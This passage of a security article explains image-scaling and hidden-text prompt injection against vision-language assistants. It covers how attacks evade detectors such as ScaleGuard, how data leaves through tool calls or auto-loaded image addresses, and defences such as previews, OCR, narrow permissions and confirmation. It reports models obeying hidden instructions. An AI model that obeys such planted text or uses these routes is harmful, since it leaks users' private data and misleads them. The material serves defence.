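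Zhao and colleagues did not publish a frequency analysis of their images, but studies of similar images support this explanation. Liu and colleagues describe weakly hidden words as faint, large-scale variations in brightness. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the spectra of plain characters and characters hidden in scenes or noise. The backgrounds added mostly short waves, while the characters lay mainly in longer ones. With the short waves removed, the share of an image encoder's strongest attention that fell on the characters rose from 59.6% to 73.7%.

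A generated image needs only enough averaging during downscaling, so the attacker can know less about the victim's software than with a classical image, which has to match the downscaling method and output size. The generated image also lacks the regularly spaced pixels that the frequency detectors of 2023 look for, so those detectors would probably miss it. But the attacker cannot leave an existing photo mostly unchanged, as Anamorpher does, and has to invent a scene with plenty of texture.

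### People may see the text before the model does

Coarse structure is poorly suited to deceiving a user because the human eye also averages fine detail when a picture is far away. A person may therefore read text that the model misses.

In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested 11 vision-language models on 56 generated pictures with hidden text. At full size, no model read more than 1.8% of the texts when asked directly. After the team shrank the pictures, usually to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models read 91% to 100%. Tu and colleagues later tested newer models on single characters and strings hidden in realistic scenes. GPT-5.2 recognised 3.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2%, while ten human participants averaged 99.0%.

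The participants knew they were looking for something. Tu and colleagues report that the background distracted them too at first, and that they found the characters by squinting or moving away from the picture. A user who glances at a photo before uploading it might therefore miss the text. But the thumbnail in a chat window could show this kind of text clearly, although it doesn't help detect a classical attack image.

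Such pictures may also look natural only within a narrow range of control strengths. Li and colleagues found that people could not perceive the hidden content at strengths below 1.2, while strengths above 1.4 produced unnatural-looking artefacts. SISS used 1.5 in its later rounds, with the same ControlNet but a different version of the image generator. Only a test with people could show whether its images look natural.

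The same property also serves the opposite aim, which is to show people a message that an automated moderator misses. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) cites earlier tests on generated pictures that hid hateful words and symbols. Six moderation classifiers reached at most about 25% accuracy, and nine vision-language models reached at most 10.2% even when the prompt mentioned illusions. Chen and Soydaner trained a detector that chooses among several processed versions of a picture. For hidden words, it relied mostly on a heavily blurred version, which again suggests that the words lie in the coarse structure.

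### Different pictures, identical model input

Downscaling can also remove a visible difference between two images. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that look different to people but become identical model inputs.

The principle is simple with area scaling at β = 4. A row of pixels with brightness 100, 100, 100 and 100 has the same average as 150, 50, 150 and 50. The second row contains stripes and the first does not, but both shrink to a single pixel of 100. In terms of the matrices used earlier, the difference between the pictures is a pattern v for which

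**K · v = 0,**

where K represents the downscaling step. Real software rounds its results, so an approximate solution can leave small differences. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore searched for whole-number patterns that cancel exactly in the software's own arithmetic. They could build such pairs for 17 of 20 preprocessing configurations and proved that their method could not do so for the other three.

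They then asked models questions whose correct answers differed between the two pictures. On all 18 pairs they scored, the model's decision scores were identical for both pictures. Further reasoning cannot help in such a case, because the relevant detail never reaches the model.

Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to measure how models fail, but an attacker could use the same principle to show a person a mark that the model never receives. The attacker would need to know exactly how the resizing software works. Switching to area scaling would not rule out the attack, because Pillow's version allowed exact matches at every ratio the team managed to reconstruct.

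## Defences for assistants and agents, 2025 and 2026

An image-scaling attack can steal data only if the hidden instructions appear in the scaled image, the user doesn't notice them, the model follows them and a tool carries them out. A defence can block any of these steps. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of downscaling them, and to show users what the model receives whenever software changes an image. It also advises them to require explicit user confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. It considers this kind of secure design the strongest defence because it also limits injections that don't involve scaling.

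### Refusing large images

An image-scaling attack works only if the picture is resized before it reaches the model. Refusing oversized files therefore stops the attack, whichever scaling kernel the attacker prepared for, as long as nothing else resizes the picture. It does not stop ordinary or faint text already in the file.

A service that rejected images wider than 2,576 pixels would turn away the 4000 × 3000 photos that ordinary phones take. It could instead accept them at full size and charge for the extra tokens. Under Anthropic's rule of one token per 28 × 28 pixel block, each photo would need 143 × 108 = 15,444 tokens, more than three times the 4,740 it uses after downscaling.

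OpenAI keeps images at full size by default for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic offers an option to reject images instead of resizing them. Both measures already come close to this defence. The providers introduced them to manage detail and cost, but they also remove a downscaling step that an attacker could use.

When a service rejects a photo as too large, the user will usually shrink it and try again. A user who does this by hand can look at the smaller file before sending it. If an app shrinks the photo automatically, the attack happens in the app instead of on the server. Browsers and screenshot programs can also undo the protection by resizing the image, so the limit works only if no component between the file and the model resizes it. The 512 × 512 images that Zhao and colleagues generated would pass any realistic limit, and a later component could still shrink them to the size at which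 their text appears.

### Showing the model input

A preview lets the user see the hidden text but doesn't remove it. Users might notice the text in Anamorpher's images at a glance, since the smaller copy contains a patch of red with writing on it. A preview would also expose the opposite trick, in which a mark visible in the original never reaches the model.

The preview has to show the exact image the model receives. The easiest way for an app to guarantee this is to resize the photo itself, show the result and send that same copy to a server that rejects images that would need resizing. Anthropic's rejection option makes this possible for Claude. If the server does the resizing, it has to send its copy back before the model runs, which takes time and data.

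The user must also be able to enlarge the preview, or it will be no more reliable than a thumbnail. Trail of Bits also wants previews in command-line tools and programming interfaces, where a program could save the processed file and offer to open it. Trail of Bits did not test how many people would look at the preview or notice the text.

A preview is of little use when an agent fetches images unattended. An agent that opens 200 web pages overnight may process thousands of pictures with nobody there to inspect them. Saving each model input would help investigators work out afterwards what the agent had read, but it would not stop the agent from following a hidden instruction, such as one to send an email.

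### Why safer resampling does not stop generated images

Developers can also change how software shrinks images so the hidden text does not appear. Area scaling and the median filter from 2020 work well against classical attack images. Zhao and colleagues tested similar measures against their generated images and found almost no effect.

The test used 100 images made from ten hidden instructions and ten scenes. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B read each image at 512 × 512 pixels and again after shrinking to 64 × 64. As before, an attack succeeded if the model found the hidden text only in the small copy.

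| Defence | Successful attacks out of 100 | Of the 68 that worked without a defence, how many still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 68 |
| Area scaling | 67 | 65 |
| Median filter over 3 × 3 pixels | 67 | 64 |
| JPEG compression, then area scaling | 69 | 65 |
| Slight blurring | 67 | 64 |
| Hiding random parts in five copies, then taking a majority vote | 68 | 64 |

The last column shows that each defence stopped three or four attacks, but two to four others began to work. Such small changes in both directions would be expected by chance.

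These results are consistent with those of 2020, because the 2020 defences suppress scattered altered pixels, while a generated image carries its text in broad light and dark areas. A letter six pixels tall in the 64-pixel copy is 48 pixels tall in the original, so a 3 × 3 filter or a slight blur barely changes it.

The filter in this test was also simpler than the 2020 one, but the older filter would probably not have done better, because a generated image has no specially altered pixels to repair.

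Area scaling is still worth using against text hidden in an existing photo. Keeping the model input large helps more against generated images, since few of them worked unless they were scaled down to a tiny size.

### ScaleGuard: comparing ten views of an image

A detector can look for text that a model can read in a small copy of a picture but not in the large one. Such text is suspicious because shrinking normally makes text harder to read. In December 2025, Zeeshan and Satti suggested checking for consistency across several sizes as a topic for future research. Zhao and colleagues built and tested such a detector, ScaleGuard.

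ScaleGuard first has a model transcribe the text in the picture at 512 pixels. It then makes nine smaller versions, using area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling at each of 256, 128 and 64 pixels, and has the model transcribe those too. If enough of the nine contain similar text that is missing from the 512-pixel version, ScaleGuard rejects the picture. Using several scaling methods makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

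The decision depends on two thresholds, one for how many small versions must agree and one for how similar their transcripts must be. Zhao and colleagues chose both on 30 attack images and 30 matching clean ones, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and left them unchanged for the test on new scenes.

To simulate an adaptive attacker, the researchers selected eight images that had got past ScaleGuard and used them to retrain the image generator. They then tested the new images on scenes not used in the retraining.

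| | Ordinary attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images tested | 70 | 40 |
| Successful without ScaleGuard | 43 (61.4%) | 17 (42.5%) |
| Successful with ScaleGuard | 17 (24.3%) | 6 (15.0%) |
| Attack images rejected | 28 (40.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |
| Successful without ScaleGuard, stricter judge | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Successful with ScaleGuard, stricter judge | 5.7% | 7.5% |

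ScaleGuard rejected 26 of the ordinary attacker's 43 effective images, along with two that would not have worked. It let through the other 17, or 40%, so an attacker who could try several images would probably succeed soon.

Retraining on images that evaded the detector appears to have weakened the adaptive attack itself, since fewer images worked even without ScaleGuard. The attack's lower final rate therefore does not show that ScaleGuard works better against attackers who know about it. Of the 17 images that worked without ScaleGuard, it let through 6 (35%), about the same share as before. The attacker also retrained only once, on eight images. Attackers could repeat the process many times, and the detectors of 2023 had looked excellent until someone designed attacks around them.

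The samples are small. Zhao and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 14.3% to 34.3% for the 24.3% figure and 5.0% to 27.5% for the 15.0% figure. The detector raised no false alarms on 70 clean images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a service that checked a million harmless photos a day would reject about 40,000 of them. The clean images also matched the attack images in style, so the test provides little evidence of how the detector would treat screenshots, posters or scanned forms. The test images apparently used the same ten hidden instructions as the images used to set the thresholds, which may have made the test easier.

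The main judge gave partial credit for partly recovered text, while the stricter one, based on Gemini, required an exact match. Under the exact-match standard, only 11 of the 70 ordinary attacks worked even without a defence, so most of the hidden instructions had come through incompletely. A garbled word may still convey the general idea of a command, but an email address with two wrong letters is useless to an attacker. ScaleGuard also reduced exact-match success, although the adaptive attacker's drop from seven successes to three could easily be chance.

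Ten views also require more processing than one. Under the block rule used above, the 512-pixel view needs 361 tokens and the nine smaller ones need 402 in total, so the number of image tokens roughly doubles. If the software enlarges each small copy to 512 pixels before the model reads it, as Zhao and colleagues did in their attack tests, the ten views need 3,610 tokens. The model also has to write ten transcripts before the assistant can begin its real task, and the study did not measure this delay.

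Zhao and colleagues did not test ScaleGuard on classical attack images, and it might miss them. An image built to reveal text at 2212 × 1659 pixels with one particular kernel could look normal in all nine small versions. A company that runs its own resizing software could improve the check by adding the image the model actually receives to the views, and by comparing the text in that image with the text in full-resolution tiles of the original.

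### Telling the model not to trust text in images

If the hidden text still reaches the model, the next defence is to stop the model from obeying it. Developers can tell the model to treat images as data, not commands, but this instruction is only more text in the same token stream as the attacker's words.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested several such measures against an attack that writes instructions in an image and adapts them to the target model. The attack does not depend on downscaling, but the results apply once hidden text has appeared. One defence was an instruction to treat the image as data. Another was an instruction to use only tools that matched the user's request. Others compressed the image heavily, or halved its resolution and enlarged it again to blur the writing.

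The most consistent defence used optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from a picture. A small model, GPT-5-mini, transcribed all the text in the image, and the assistant's model received the transcript along with the image and the user's request. The best version also repeated the user's request after the untrusted material, a technique commonly called a "sandwich".

| Model | Attack success rate without a defence | With OCR and a sandwich |
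|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% |

The improvement was large for two of the models, but GPT-5.5 still followed the attacker's instructions about one time in five, and no defence brought the rate close to zero on all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest model to attack without protection and the hardest with it, so a developer can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work equally well on another.

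To detect an image-scaling attack, the OCR program has to read the scaled image that the model receives. If it reads the uploaded original, it will miss the hidden text and give the assistant an empty transcript, which wrongly suggests that the image is safe.

Some models resist simple instructions without added defences. In *多模態注入*, Eric (2026) sent an open Gemma 4 model a poster for an invented event, along with a note containing a made-up secret. In five runs, the poster also carried an attacker's instruction in clear print, and in another five it carried the same instruction in low-contrast lettering. The model reported the event details correctly every time and never followed the instruction or revealed the secret.

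Ten refusals of one fixed instruction are weak evidence of general resistance. The same instruction also failed in all five runs in which Eric supplied it as ordinary text, so it may have been a poor attack. Eric concludes only that the picture reached the model and that this injection did not work. The adaptive attack in *Repeat-After-Me* is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do.

### How OWASP classifies hidden instructions

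The *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project published on August 3, 2026, is a widely used list of risks for applications built on language models. Image-scaling attacks fall under LLM01, prompt injection, and have no separate entry. Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the new edition extended this entry to attacks that hide instructions in images or audio.

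Other entries cover what happens after the model obeys hidden instructions. LLM03, excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, applies when the assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Vivian adds LLM10, improper output handling, for cases where the program around the model uses its answer unsafely. For models that act with their own tools and memory, OWASP also refers developers to its separate list for agents.

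The 2026 ranking gave a quarter of the weight to records of real incidents and three quarters to a vote by practitioners. Respan reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims did not recognise the attacks. An attack that leaves no visible trace in the user's copy of a photo is especially easy to miss.

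Whichever explanation is right, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow an instruction, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. In a September announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommended "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do".

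### Narrow permissions

Such controls work outside the model, so they still work when the model follows the hidden text. OWASP recommends giving an assistant fewer tools, tools that do less, and fewer permissions for each. In one example Respan describes, an extension that is needed only to read a mailbox can also send email. If the extension couldn't send email, an attacker's text could still influence the model, but the attacker would lose an obvious way to get the data out.

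The calendar theft needed access to private data and a way to send it to the attacker. An assistant that describes photos needs neither. One that manages appointments needs access to the calendar, but it could work without email or be limited to sending invitations to people already in the user's contacts.

Respan also describes a fixed policy program that checks each privileged request just before it runs. For example, if a rule allows calendar data to go only to addresses within the user's company, the program compares the recipient's address with the rule and blocks an email to anyone else, however persuasive the model's request is. Unlike an instruction to the model, the rule is not part of the text that the model interprets.

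Removing permissions makes assistants less useful, because people want them to handle unexpected requests and each removed permission makes some legitimate task impossible. Someone also has to write the permission rules, update them and deal with cases where they block legitimate work.

Developers can overlook some of the ways data can leak. Vivian points out that some chat interfaces automatically load any picture whose web address appears in the model's answer. An attacker could have the model put private data into that address, and the user's browser would send the data to the attacker's server when it requested the picture. This requires no email tool and would not trigger a confirmation prompt for tool calls. The interface has to block such automatic requests or restrict them to trusted sites.

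Restricting an assistant's permissions also doesn't prevent false answers. Vivian describes a 2025 study by Clusmann and colleagues, who printed small or low-contrast instructions on medical images. The models still named the type of scan and the organ correctly, but reported that a diseased organ looked healthy. A system with no tools could make this mistake. For medical decisions like these, someone has to check the original scan instead of relying on the model's description.

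### Confirmation and the habit of approving

Some assistants need powerful tools, and the remaining safeguard for them is to ask the user before acting. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends human approval for high-risk actions, such as sending email outside an organisation. Asking for approval could have stopped the calendar theft, but Zapier's trust setting had turned off confirmation.

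One objection is that people approve such requests by habit. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, its user will have approved more than a thousand harmless requests within a month, and will probably have stopped reading them or turned them off.

How well a confirmation prompt works depends on how carefully the user reads it. In the earlier hypothetical attack, the model made the attacker's tool call in 36% of attempts. If the user approves nine out of ten of these calls without reading them, the attack still succeeds in 32% of attempts. If the user reads carefully and approves only one in ten, it succeeds in less than 4%.

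People are less likely to read confirmation requests if an assistant asks about every action. Trail of Bits recommends confirmation for sensitive tool calls. An assistant that asks only before it sends private data, spends money or deletes files might do so a few times a week, and could still check the weather without approval.

A confirmation prompt that shows the recipient's full address and the calendar entries about to be sent makes a theft much easier to spot than one that shows only a tool's name and a "yes" button. The program should take these details directly from the tool call. If the model writes the description, an attacker can use hidden text to instruct it to describe the email as a routine backup.

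Neither change makes confirmation reliable, because an attacker can also make a harmful request look ordinary. Someone who often asks an assistant to share meeting times may well approve one more message to an unfamiliar address. The better reply to the objection is to settle as many cases as possible with permissions and fixed rules, so that the user judges only the few that remain.

An unattended agent has no user to ask for approval. It can stop and wait, which defeats much of the purpose of running it overnight, or it can queue risky actions for someone to review in the morning. For anything it does immediately, its permissions have to be narrow enough that its owner could accept the result even if an attacker had written the instruction.
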